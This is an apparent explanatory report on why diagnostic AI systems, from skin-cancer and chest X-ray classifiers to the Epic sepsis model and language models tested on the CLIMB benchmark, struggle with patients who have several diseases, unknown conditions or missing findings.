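A trained system can name only the diseases its developers included. In a 2019 competition for skin-cancer programs, developers trained their programs on 25,331 images in eight categories. The organisers then tested them on 8,238 images, 2,047 of which belonged to none of those categories. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, 2022) reports that the 25 best programs classified 47.1% of those 2,047 images as malignant. In a clinic, many of those patients would have had unnecessary biopsies.

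With a separate yes-or-no answer for each category, a program could reject all eight. But the training images contained no examples of other conditions, so the programs were not trained to distinguish the listed diseases from others. An unfamiliar harmless lesion can still resemble melanoma more than anything else in the training images.

Some researchers still test a program only on the conditions it was trained to recognize. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, published in 2026, uses the same competition images but removes all 2,047 unknown ones, because the program covers only the eight trained categories. This is a fair way to measure how well the program tells the eight apart, but it doesn't show how often the program would misclassify a patient with another condition.

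The five-class chest program has the same gap. It has no class for fluid in the lungs from heart failure, so it might well classify the woman's film as pneumonia even if she had no infection. Her doctors would then see a confident answer, with no indication that the program cannot identify fluid from heart failure.

### Learning the treatment instead of the disease

Training reinforces any cue that helps a model predict the label, even one that is not part of the disease, which researchers call a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a clear example in a widely used program that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The program was trained on a US collection of 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, which Bahram and colleagues later used.

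A radiologist reviewing the program's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then recorded which test films showed a drain and found one in 80% of the films with a collapsed lung. The program's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a gap that its respectable overall AUC of 0.87 did not show. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives could depend on someone noticing the condition.

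A companion disease could serve as a shortcut in the same way. About half of the CheXpert films with fluid in the lung tissue also show fluid around the lung, so a program might partly rely on the fluid around the lung to detect fluid in the tissue. It would then tend to miss heart failure in a patient without fluid around the lung, and to suspect it in a patient whose fluid around the lung came from cancer. No study described here has measured how often this happens. Some developers deliberately build such links into their programs, as *C2A* did with its co-occurrence figures. This should improve accuracy for typical patients but may reduce it for unusual ones.

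Combining image collections can also inflate a program's scores. Bahram and colleagues took their tuberculosis and COVID-19 films from different collections than the rest, so a program could score well on those classes partly by recognising where an image came from.

### Rare combinations and hidden subgroups

Rare conditions receive little weight in training because the usual procedure adds up the program's errors over all the films. If a finding appears on one film in 100, a program that always answers "no" has a small total error. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) notes that this method under-trains rare diseases. In the skin-cancer competition, moles made up more than half of the training images, while two of the eight categories had fewer than 300 images each, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

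Combinations of findings are rarer than single findings. Fourteen findings can combine in 16,384 ways, so a collection of 112,120 films would have about seven films of each combination if they were spread evenly. In practice, a few combinations are common and most are very rare or absent.

A program that has learned each disease from clear-cut X-rays has little basis for recognizing them when they overlap. For example, pneumonia and fluid from heart failure can occupy the same part of the lung, and the fluid can hide the edges of the infected patch. A program doesn't need examples of every combination if each disease looks the same whether or not others are present. An enlarged heart and a broken rib appear in different parts of the X-ray, so learning each separately may be enough.

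Average scores can hide failures of this kind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, in which a single label covers several groups of patients and the program does badly on one of them. A hip fracture detection program they re-examined had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of the less common fractures through the neck of the thigh bone. These were 13% of the fractures in the test (81 of 643), but the rates imply that they made up about seven of the 12 or so that the program missed.

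Such groups are hard to find without knowing what to look for. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried an automatic method that sorts cases into clusters the program represents in similar ways. It worked well on the films of collapsed lungs, where drains appeared on 17% of the films in a cluster with many errors and on 84% in one with few. On the limb X-rays, the share of films showing worn joints or metal implants differed by only three or four percentage points between clusters, so the method would not have revealed either group.

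*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that the usual check, comparing results by recorded attributes such as age or sex, cannot detect groups defined by something nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses the same problem in collections that lack the relevant details. A hospital can check a pneumonia program on patients who also have heart failure only if its records reliably show both conditions.

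### The Epic sepsis model

The same difficulties affect programs that analyze medical records. The best-studied example is a model that Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018 to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is high. It estimates only the risk of sepsis and suggests no other explanation for the signs it detects.

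Other diseases can change those signs. This woman might breathe fast because of her heart failure and COPD, which could make her look septic when she is not. If she took a drug that slows the heart, as many people with heart failure do, she could become septic without the usual racing pulse.

In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined how patient mix affected the Epic sepsis model, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine US hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The study compared hospitals, and only nine of them, so it does not show that the model gave less accurate scores to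 patients with several diseases.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests, including those nine hospitals, and found that the original model's average AUC was 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The patients most likely to develop sepsis also have the most confusing signs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at one academic centre. Heart failure was present in 43% of stays with sepsis and 26% of those without, and COPD in 27% and 18% respectively.

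Kamran and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model detected sepsis or the doctors' reaction to it. They calculated its accuracy three times, counting only the scores it had given up to a certain point in the stay:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
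| Until the first order for a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors began to act, the model did no better than chance. It used prescriptions such as antibiotics as evidence, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. Like the chest drain, the antibiotics were a sign of treatment. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the model had less information early in the stay. But an alert has little value once the doctor has already thought of the diagnosis, as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) also points out.

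Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital group trains on its own patients, and it has largely overcome the treatment problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness.

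The evidence from another hospital group is slightly less clear. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 encounters, so its scores could not influence treatment. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, accuracy did not drop before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell from an AUC of 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate test. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not worsen significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with their lactate result.

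The second version still does less well with sicker patients. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 at the two health systems that consisted of a single specialist referral centre, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the other two. Dutta and colleagues found 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They explain that most patients in intensive care are already at high risk, which makes them harder for the model to tell apart. Emergency departments also treat many people with minor problems, who are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Part of the gap therefore comes from differences between the patients, and would remain even with a better model.

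The headline AUC can also overstate the model's performance. Researchers usually calculate it from each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but ward staff see a stream of scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared evaluation by patient with evaluation by individual score on 31,951 hospital stays. The second version's AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by individual score. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and found that only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

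None of these studies directly compares patients who have several diseases with similar patients who have one. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*. They trained separate models for 27 groups of patients defined by their other conditions, and accuracy varied between the groups. However, the data may have included measurements taken after sepsis had begun, so the results are weak evidence. It is plausible that comorbidity itself weakens sepsis models, but the evidence still comes mainly from differences between hospitals and wards. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

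### Systems that read many findings well

Trained systems can do well on several findings at once when developers design and test them for that purpose. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* describes a 2025 comparison of one such system with four radiologists. The system and the radiologists each read 229 CT scans of the chest and abdomen for the same 16 features. The system's overall AUC was 0.88, against 0.78 to 0.81 for the radiologists.

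The system's advantage over the radiologists was clearest for blood vessels, bones and features that depend on measurement. The radiologists did poorly on several of these, such as a widened lung artery, low bone density and excess fat around the heart. They may pay less attention to such features when a patient has come to hospital for something else, which is a good reason to have software check for them. The system was near chance on urinary stones, with an AUC of 0.52, and relatively weak on masses in solid organs and on airspace disease.

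The Danish results were similar. The four commercial tools remained reliable for collapsed lungs on films with four or more findings, but their performance fell most for airspace disease. A second condition seems to cause much more trouble when it resembles the one the system is meant to detect than when it merely appears on the same image.

Pneumonia and fluid from a failing heart can both appear as airspace disease on a chest X-ray. If a woman had both conditions, a system that reported airspace disease and an enlarged heart would be correct about both findings, but her doctors would still have to work out whether she needed antibiotics, diuretics or both.

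## Why do language models settle on one diagnosis?

Language models usually find one of a patient's diseases and miss the others, even when asked for all of them. The most detailed evidence comes from CLIMB, the benchmark behind the exact-set scores quoted earlier. Kesmen and colleagues used it to work out how models miss the second disease. The models often listed several diseases, but they mostly asked questions about the one that the patient's first complaint suggested. Researchers have proposed several causes but tested only some of them.

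### How CLIMB makes its patients

Existing case notes rarely vary the number of diseases in a controlled way, so Kesmen and colleagues created their own patient cases from two sources. One was ePOCT+, the decision algorithm for sick children. The other was DDXPlus, a public collection of about 1.3 million computer-generated patients, each with one of 49 diseases that can cause a cough, sore throat or trouble breathing.

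A program picked one to four diseases for each new patient, favouring common ones and ones that tend to occur together. It took the findings for each disease from a path through ePOCT+ or from a DDXPlus patient of similar age and the same sex, then merged them. It discarded impossible combinations and required each disease to contribute at least one finding that the patient's other diseases did not. It also added one or two unrelated complaints from a survey of everyday symptoms, because real patients mention those too. This produced 800 patients from each source, 200 for each number of diseases. A typical DDXPlus patient had 15 findings with one disease and 38 with four.

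Kesmen and colleagues tested six language models with full information and in a consultation. With full information, a model read the opening complaint and every finding at once. In a consultation, it saw only the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, and could ask up to 20 questions, which a second language model playing the patient answered from the record. If the 74-year-old woman were a CLIMB patient, the model in a consultation might start with "breathless" and would learn about her fever only if it asked. In both tests, the model was given a list of candidate diseases and told to name every one the patient had. In the consultation, it was also warned not to stop after finding one likely disease.

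No model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of consultations, averaged over patients with one to four conditions. Giving the models full information helped, but not much when patients had more than one disease. With full information, GPT-5.6 named the exact set on the DDXPlus cases for 30% of patients with one condition, 10% with two, 3.5% with three and 0.5% with four. On the ePOCT+ cases its scores fell less sharply, from 39% to 24%, 12% and 10%.

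Models scored lower when they had to question the patient themselves, regardless of how many conditions the patient had. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model on DDXPlus patients with one disease, fell from 76.5% with full information to 22% in consultations. But averaged over the six models, scores fell about as steeply from one condition to several with full information as in consultations. Consultations and coexisting diseases therefore seem to be separate difficulties.

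For patients with one disease, the models typically returned about two, so a correct diagnosis often came with a wrong one. When patients had more diseases, the models missed a larger share of them. With full information, they found 89% of the true diseases in patients with one condition and 55% in patients with four. In consultations, they found 70% and 32%.

Telling the models how many conditions a patient had helped when there was one condition but had mixed effects when there were more, because the models often named the right number of diseases but the wrong ones. When the models named four diseases for a four-condition patient after reading the full record, only 7% of those sets were correct.

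### Poor questions and poor use of the answers

A model could miss a second disease because it never collected the evidence or because it misread the evidence it had. To distinguish these causes, Kesmen and colleagues built 168 pairs of patients from seven respiratory diseases. One patient in a pair might have only influenza and the other both influenza and bronchitis, and both would start with the same complaint. GPT-5.6 chose its questions from a list of 49, and a program answered them from the patient's record.

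The researchers compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a program that follows a branching series of questions. They had trained the tree on about 10,750 other patients to ask, at each point, the question that would most reduce uncertainty about which diseases the patient had. They then had GPT-5.6 diagnose patients from the answers the tree had collected, and a simple statistical classifier diagnose them from the answers GPT-5.6 had collected. The table shows how often each combination identified a patient's exact set of diseases.

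| Source of the evidence | Diagnosis made by | One disease | Two diseases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6 | 35.7% | 17.3% |
| Tree's questions | Tree | 92.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.6's questions | Classifier | 73.8% | 45.8% |
| Tree's questions | Classifier | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| Tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 47.0% | 23.2% |
| Full record | GPT-5.6 | 42.3% | 26.2% |
| Full record | Classifier | 85.7% | 78.6% |

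GPT-5.6 asked worse questions than the tree. For two-disease patients, the classifier did 27 points worse with the answers to GPT-5.6's questions than with the answers to the tree's, even though GPT-5.6 almost always used all 20 questions and the tree averaged 7.5. For one-disease patients, the difference was only about 15 points. GPT-5.6 also used evidence poorly. Given the whole record of a two-disease patient, it named exactly the right diseases about a quarter of the time, while the classifier did so more than three-quarters of the time.

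GPT-5.6's questions revealed less partly because it did not adapt them enough. The second disease changes some of the patient's answers, and the tree changed its route in response, while GPT-5.6 mostly did not adjust its questions. This difference was modest over the first five questions but grew as the interview went on.

The tree and this classifier, like the classifier in the earlier comparison, had trained on patients from the same generator, so their scores show only that the answers contained enough information to identify both diseases.

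### The pull of the first complaint

In CLIMB's main test, DDXPlus patients always opened with a complaint from their most severe disease, so a model that favoured the disease behind that complaint might just have been favouring the most severe one. To rule this out, Kesmen and colleagues used 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice. The patient's opening listed three findings from one disease in one interview and three from the other disease in the other.

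The model found the disease that came up first in the consultation 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time. Most often, in 47% of consultations, it named the first disease but not the other, and it named both in only 17%. Another model, Gemma-4, showed a weaker form of the same bias, finding the first disease 58% of the time and the other 41%. Ly and colleagues found the same kind of anchoring in emergency doctors when the arrival note mentioned heart failure.

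Three findings that all point to one disease are a stronger hint than most patients give, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers found a smaller effect in 54 of the ordinary cases. In these, the patient opened with a single complaint and had another, equally severe disease. Four openly available models ran the interviews. After each question, a fresh copy of the model read the transcript and listed the diseases the evidence supported so far. The disease suggested by the opening complaint was 8 points ahead of the other at the start and 16 points ahead at the end, though the margin of error on the second figure runs from 2 to 29 points. The fresh copy had not seen the interviewer's own hypotheses, so the lead must have grown because of the questions the interviewer chose. A model that starts with "swollen ankles" would ask the woman about her heart, and the transcript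 would fill up with evidence about it.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, found something similar in emergency triage, where the task is to rate a patient's urgency from 1 to 5. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient in stages. Their ratings were about as accurate after the first four turns, which contained the main complaint, as after the whole conversation. Deleting those four turns changed their accuracy, but deleting later ones made almost no difference. Two of the models could pick out warning signs from the later turns when the researchers asked them to, but the models had trouble combining these signs with what came first.

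In the same study, three experienced clinicians rated urgency in 50 of the same conversations. Both they and the models could choose when to commit to a rating, and the clinicians tended to wait longer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the correct rating and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. This gap is some of the clearest evidence that clinicians handle information better than models as it arrives. However, the conversations were artificial, and the clinicians' near-perfect scores suggest that the scripts were clearer than real patients are. Judging urgency is also different from making a diagnosis.

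Models sometimes abandon their first diagnosis. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites research in which models dropped a correct early assessment in favour of a later suggestion. In CLIMB, some correct diagnoses also appeared on the models' working lists and later disappeared.

### Shared symptoms and extra questions

If models rely mainly on what a patient says first, they should notice a second disease more often when the patient opens with symptoms that both diseases cause. Kesmen and colleagues tested this with 97 patients who had two equally severe diseases with symptoms in common. Each patient opened with one finding from the first disease, plus either two more symptoms of that disease alone or two symptoms that both diseases cause. The shared symptoms raised GPT-5.6's recall of the second disease from 37% to 51%.

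This was only partly a gain, because GPT-5.6 often named the second disease instead of the first. It named both in 32% of consultations, up from 27%, but that increase could be due to chance. If the woman mentioned breathlessness first, which heart failure and pneumonia both cause, GPT-5.6 might be more likely to mention pneumonia but would not reliably mention both.

The models may settle on one diagnosis because they stop asking questions too soon, a form of premature closure. GPT-5.6 usually stopped after about seven questions. To test this explanation, the researchers made it continue after it had offered a diagnosis, for up to 20 questions in all. After 20 questions, its working list contained an average of 1.3 correct diseases for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diseases, so the Jaccard score did not improve. The four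 open models did no better. For patients with one disease, their exact-set recovery fell from 25% after three questions to 15% after 20.

To find the second disease, these models need to change what they ask about, and asking for longer does not make them do that. Stopping early is therefore not the main reason they miss it.

### The single-hypothesis tracker

Kesmen and colleagues describe this behaviour by comparing two imaginary doctors. A "set tracker" judges each disease separately, so its chance of finding heart failure is the same whether or not the patient also has pneumonia. A "single-hypothesis tracker" divides a fixed total of belief among all the diseases, as the one-disease Bayesian programs did, so more belief in one disease means less for the others. It asks only about the disease that currently leads. At the end it names every disease whose share passes some threshold, so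 with a threshold of 0.3 it can name at most three.

Once the tracker strongly favors one disease, it also assigns little value to further questions. The paper measures the value of a question in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the tracker assigns a total probability of ε to diseases other than the leader, and there are n candidate diseases, the expected information from any question is at most H(ε) + ε log₂(n − 1), where H(ε) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability ε. With 49 diseases and 99% of the probability on heart failure, this limit is about 0.14 bits. A doctor who judged pneumonia separately might still be quite unsure about it, and would see much more value in asking about chills or a cough.

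Two of the paper's results are evidence against language models being set trackers. Given the full record, the models found 2.2 diseases per four-disease patient. Their results with one-disease patients imply that they would have found about 3.5 if they judged each disease separately. This estimate assumes that the diseases in both groups were equally easy to recognise, which may not be true.

The matched respiratory patients allow a fairer test because the same disease appears alone in one patient and alongside another disease in the other. Adding the second disease lowered GPT-5.6's recall of the first by 11 points when it was given the tree's evidence and by 8 points when it was given the full record. The recall of the classifier, which judges each disease separately, fell by 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT-5.6's drop was significantly larger than the classifier's only with the tree's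 evidence. The presence of one disease therefore probably does make GPT-5.6 more likely to miss another, but the evidence for this is weaker with the full record.

That does not show that the model tracks only one hypothesis. The shared-symptom result fits both accounts, as Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge. In the matched test, GPT-5.6 also named two or more diseases in 42% of its consultations with patients who had only one, so it can put several diseases on its list. The researchers say their account does not model how a language model computes its answer. It usefully describes how the models choose questions and how diseases compete in their answers.

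### How far to trust CLIMB

CLIMB's low scores don't show how well these models would do in a hospital. The patients are synthetic, and the program that made them mostly added the findings of one disease to those of another. In real patients, one disease or its treatment can hide or change the signs of another. For example, a heart drug can prevent the racing pulse of sepsis. The DDXPlus cases also rely on a language model's estimates of which diseases often occur together.

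No clinicians took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. Some of the scoring is also harsh. DDXPlus lists both influenza and the broader category of upper respiratory infection, so a model that named both for a patient with influenza would fail on exact-set recovery, even though the answer is medically reasonable. This may partly explain why scores were low even for patients with one disease, where GPT-5.6 scored only 30% with the full record. Telling the models that patients may have several diseases probably also encouraged them to add extra ones.

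The paired experiments are more convincing than the overall scores because they tested the same model on the same patient, or nearly the same one, and changed one thing. Unclear labels and unrealistic records would affect both sides of the comparison. However, most of these experiments used only GPT-5.6.

Kesmen and colleagues ran every model with reasoning off or at the lowest setting, partly to save money and partly because earlier research had found that reasoning models lose as much accuracy in long conversations as other models do. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models that would probably score higher, particularly with reasoning switched on, but CLIMB provides no evidence on whether the first complaint would also influence them less.

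### Blood-cancer cases

Models that can reason at length also have trouble seeking information. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models, many of them reasoning models, on 20 invented blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, covering the first outpatient visit, the work-up in hospital and the planning of long-term treatment. In each round, a model had to request test results one at a time and give a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan.

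The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall. All 32 models did worst on the differential, averaging 44% compared with 67% for the diagnosis. This is consistent with Rao and colleagues' findings on teaching cases. The models requested about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available.

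Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69, but more capable models may both ask for more information and understand it better. The correlation is therefore not enough to support Braitsch and colleagues' conclusion that failure to seek information is the main limit on performance. Models did not improve when CLIMB forced them to ask more.

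The evidence on anchoring is mixed. Of the 323 runs in which a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, 212 (66%) also ended with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. But so did 156 (51%) of the 307 runs that began with a correct one, mostly because the last round required an exact subtype, such as a particular genetic form of leukaemia. A model that answered "acute myeloid leukaemia" throughout could be marked down without having fixed on a wrong diagnosis.

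The models also differed widely in how often they corrected their initial errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Some language models can therefore recover from an early mistake.

Braitsch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 review the written reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full. The most common errors it flagged were stopping the search after one plausible explanation, premature closure and anchoring. But it found errors in only 9% of the 1,008 passages and rated 91% as good clinical reasoning. Yet the models' average score on the cases was 56%, so a doctor cannot judge whether a diagnosis is right from how well the model explains it. The researchers compare these errors to those of novice clinicians, but no clinicians worked through the cases.

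### Possible causes

Conversation seems to be part of the problem, and not only in medicine. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models scored 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. They also relied too heavily on their own earlier wrong answers. But conversation cannot fully explain why models miss the second disease, because GPT-5.6 missed it even when given the full record.

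Another possible cause is that models tend to answer regardless of the evidence. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of a set of medical examination questions. The models could decline to answer, but on average they still chose a wrong option on these questions about 70% of the time. Instructing them to hold back when unsure cut this to 48%. For four of the five models, accuracy on the intact questions dropped by only about one point, so the instruction did not simply make them decline questions indiscriminately.

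Handler and colleagues also gave the models realistic health questions that lacked important details. When nothing in the question sounded dangerous, the models gave specific guidance too soon in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When the question suggested an emergency, they did so in only 5% to 36%. Other language models graded these answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. This suggests that the models respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

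*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may answer too soon. The model may be overconfident in a wrong diagnosis, or it may have low confidence and answer anyway because its training favours giving a response. The paper proposes measuring both the model's confidence and its decision to answer, but does not run the test. Handler and colleagues got an improvement from one instruction, which suggests that the second reason accounts for some of the problem.

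Many researchers suspect that the deeper cause is training on material with one right answer, such as examination questions and published cases. Braitsch and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn mostly from complete cases and so never learn to look for what is missing. Both ideas are plausible, but neither CLIMB nor the blood-cancer study tested them.

Results from outside diagnosis offer some support. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on questions with at least two correct options, in subjects such as law, news and biomedicine. The best model picked exactly the right options 41.8% of the time, and nearly all the models picked too few. Xu and colleagues suggest that single-answer training is the cause, though they did not test this either. When they told three of the models how many options were correct, the rate of exact matches rose from 33% to 54%.

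CLIMB's results are a problem for this explanation, because its models listed too many diseases for patients with up to three conditions, and telling them the true number helped little. CLIMB's instructions, which urged the models to look for more diseases, may partly explain the difference. The models may also have often failed to identify the right diseases, so that knowing the number was little help. Training on single answers could still explain why the models' questions stay on one disease, but it does not explain their long lists.

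The way developers reward models during training could have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the successful ones. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each attempt names one diagnosis and earns a point for any correct one, the model has no incentive to find a second disease, and its answers can collapse onto the easier diagnosis. In the woman's case, a model that answers "heart failure" in all eight of its attempts earns eight points, the same as if it had answered "heart failure" four times and "pneumonia" four times.

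Zhang and colleagues changed the reward so that attempts naming the same correct disease share a single point. The eight identical answers would earn one point in total, and the mixed answers would earn two. They used this reward, along with several other changes, to train a model to predict a patient's diagnoses at the next hospital visit. It found more of the true diagnoses than any system they compared it with. But predicting future diagnosis codes from past ones is a different task from diagnosing a patient. It is also unclear whether the models in CLIMB were trained with the kind of reward that Zhang and colleagues criticise, because the companies behind them have not published enough about their training.

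## Why is ruling a diagnosis out harder than suggesting one?

A system can suggest a disease because one finding fits. The 74-year-old woman with heart failure and pneumonia is breathless, so a system can suggest a lung clot, and a wrong suggestion does little harm. Her doctors need evidence against the clot to rule it out. That is harder to get, because the absence of a finding may mean little even when its presence would point strongly to a disease.

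Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15% of patients like her have a lung clot, and that one calf is swollen in 30% of people with a clot and 5% of people without one. A swollen calf would raise the probability of a clot from 15% to 51%. Two normal calves would lower it only to 11.5%, because most people with a clot have normal calves, so the absence of swelling does little to rule out a clot.

### What a negative result is worth

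To rule out a disease, doctors need to look for something that nearly everyone with it has, and not find it. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

Suppose a blood test for clots has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. Among 2,000 patients like the woman, 300 have a clot, and the test misses 15 of them. Of the 1,700 without a clot, 680 test negative. So 15 of the 695 patients who test negative, or 2.2%, have a clot. If the sensitivity were 80%, the test would miss 60 clots, and 8.1% of the patients who test negative would have one.

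Whether 2.2% is low enough depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a doctor considers a missed clot 40 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. Scanning 40 patients is worthwhile if it finds at least one clot, so the threshold is one in 40, or 2.5%. A 2.2% risk is below that, so the doctor can stop looking. For a mild illness that clears up on its own, the same doctor might stop at 20%.

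A ranked list of diagnoses has no such threshold. A clot in fourth place might have a probability of 10% or 0.1%, and a system that ranks by likelihood will put a rare, dangerous disease near the bottom even when it is too likely to ignore. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that language models are unsafe for triage without a clinician because they are trained to produce probable and helpful text, while in triage one missed catastrophe outweighs many false alarms. This is an opinion paper, and several of its authors work for a company, Atman Labs.

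A model can name a dangerous disease and still dismiss it. In one example, a woman reports a headache that began the day before but doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds. When prompted, the model lists bleeding around the brain as a possibility, but it advises against the lumbar puncture that could detect it. That answer would get full marks on a test that only counts the correct diagnoses on a list.

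### Why other illnesses weaken a negative result

The usual blood test for clots measures D-dimer, a fragment that dissolving clots release. Infection and heart failure can also raise it, so patients like the woman often test positive without having a clot. Suppose these false positives cut specificity from 40% to 15%, while sensitivity stays at 95%.

| Among 2,000 patients, 300 of them with a clot | Specificity 40% | Specificity 15% |
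| --- | --- | --- |
| Clot present, test negative | 15 | 15 |
| No clot, test negative | 680 | 255 |
| Chance of a clot after a negative result | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Chance of a clot after a positive result | 21.8% | 16.5% |

The test misses the same 15 clots in both columns, but fewer of the patients without a clot now test negative, so the missed clots make up a larger share of the negative results. The woman's 5.6% chance of a clot is above the doctor's threshold, so she needs a scan even though her test was negative. Only 270 patients now test negative, instead of 695, and a positive result barely changes the starting probability of 15%.

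With a specificity of 40%, a negative result brings the probability of disease below 2.5% if the patient's starting probability is about 17% or less. With a specificity of 15%, the starting probability has to be about 7% or less. At that specificity, the test would need a sensitivity of about 98% to bring the woman's probability back down to 2.2%. This calculation may be optimistic, because other illnesses and their treatment can also lower sensitivity. Blood thinners, for example, can reduce D-dimer.

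People are also tempted to skip the test when a patient has another condition. Once ultrasound has confirmed heart failure, a clot is less likely because heart failure can explain the symptoms, but the patient may have both. The emergency doctors who tested less often for clots when the arrival note mentioned heart failure may have overlooked that possibility.

Small remaining risks also add up. A patient with several conditions usually has a longer differential, so doctors have more diseases to exclude. If they rule out ten diseases that each still have a 2% probability, and the diseases are independent, the patient has an 18% chance of having at least one of them.

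### Absent or not recorded

All of this assumes that somebody did the test. With the earlier invented figures for pneumonia and fever, a normal temperature would lower the probability of pneumonia from 10% to 2.4%. If nobody took her temperature, the probability should stay at 10%, but a program that reads the blank as "no fever" would still lower it to 2.4%.

INTERNIST-1 avoided this problem by having users enter absent findings separately. A system that reads free text has to distinguish findings the patient denied from findings nobody mentioned, and it can mistake either for the other. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a system that extracts findings with a language model and matches them to a standard list of symptoms. In 26 cases, the system turned the denial of a symptom into a positive finding. A denial of coughing up blood became coughing up blood, and a denial of pain became an inability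 to feel pain.

For a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the same system listed seven symptoms as absent. The patient had denied only one of them, and the language model had inferred the other six. These supposed negative findings pushed the score for sarcoidosis below zero.

In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell when missing information justifies answering "no". They generated 2,500 pairs of questions on subjects such as student records, grant rules and reasons not to prescribe a drug. Both questions in a pair came with the same facts, which did not mention the item being asked about. The right answer was "no" in the version where the source covered everything relevant, and "unknown" in the version where it did not.

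When asked a plain question, the three models wrongly answered "no" for 37% to 76% of the incomplete sources. Explicit rules and step-by-step reasoning cut this to between 12% and 28%. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that it was incomplete, correctly answering "unknown" at most 28% of the time even with the better instructions. Most clinical notes don't state that they are incomplete either, since doctors seldom write down the questions they didn't ask.

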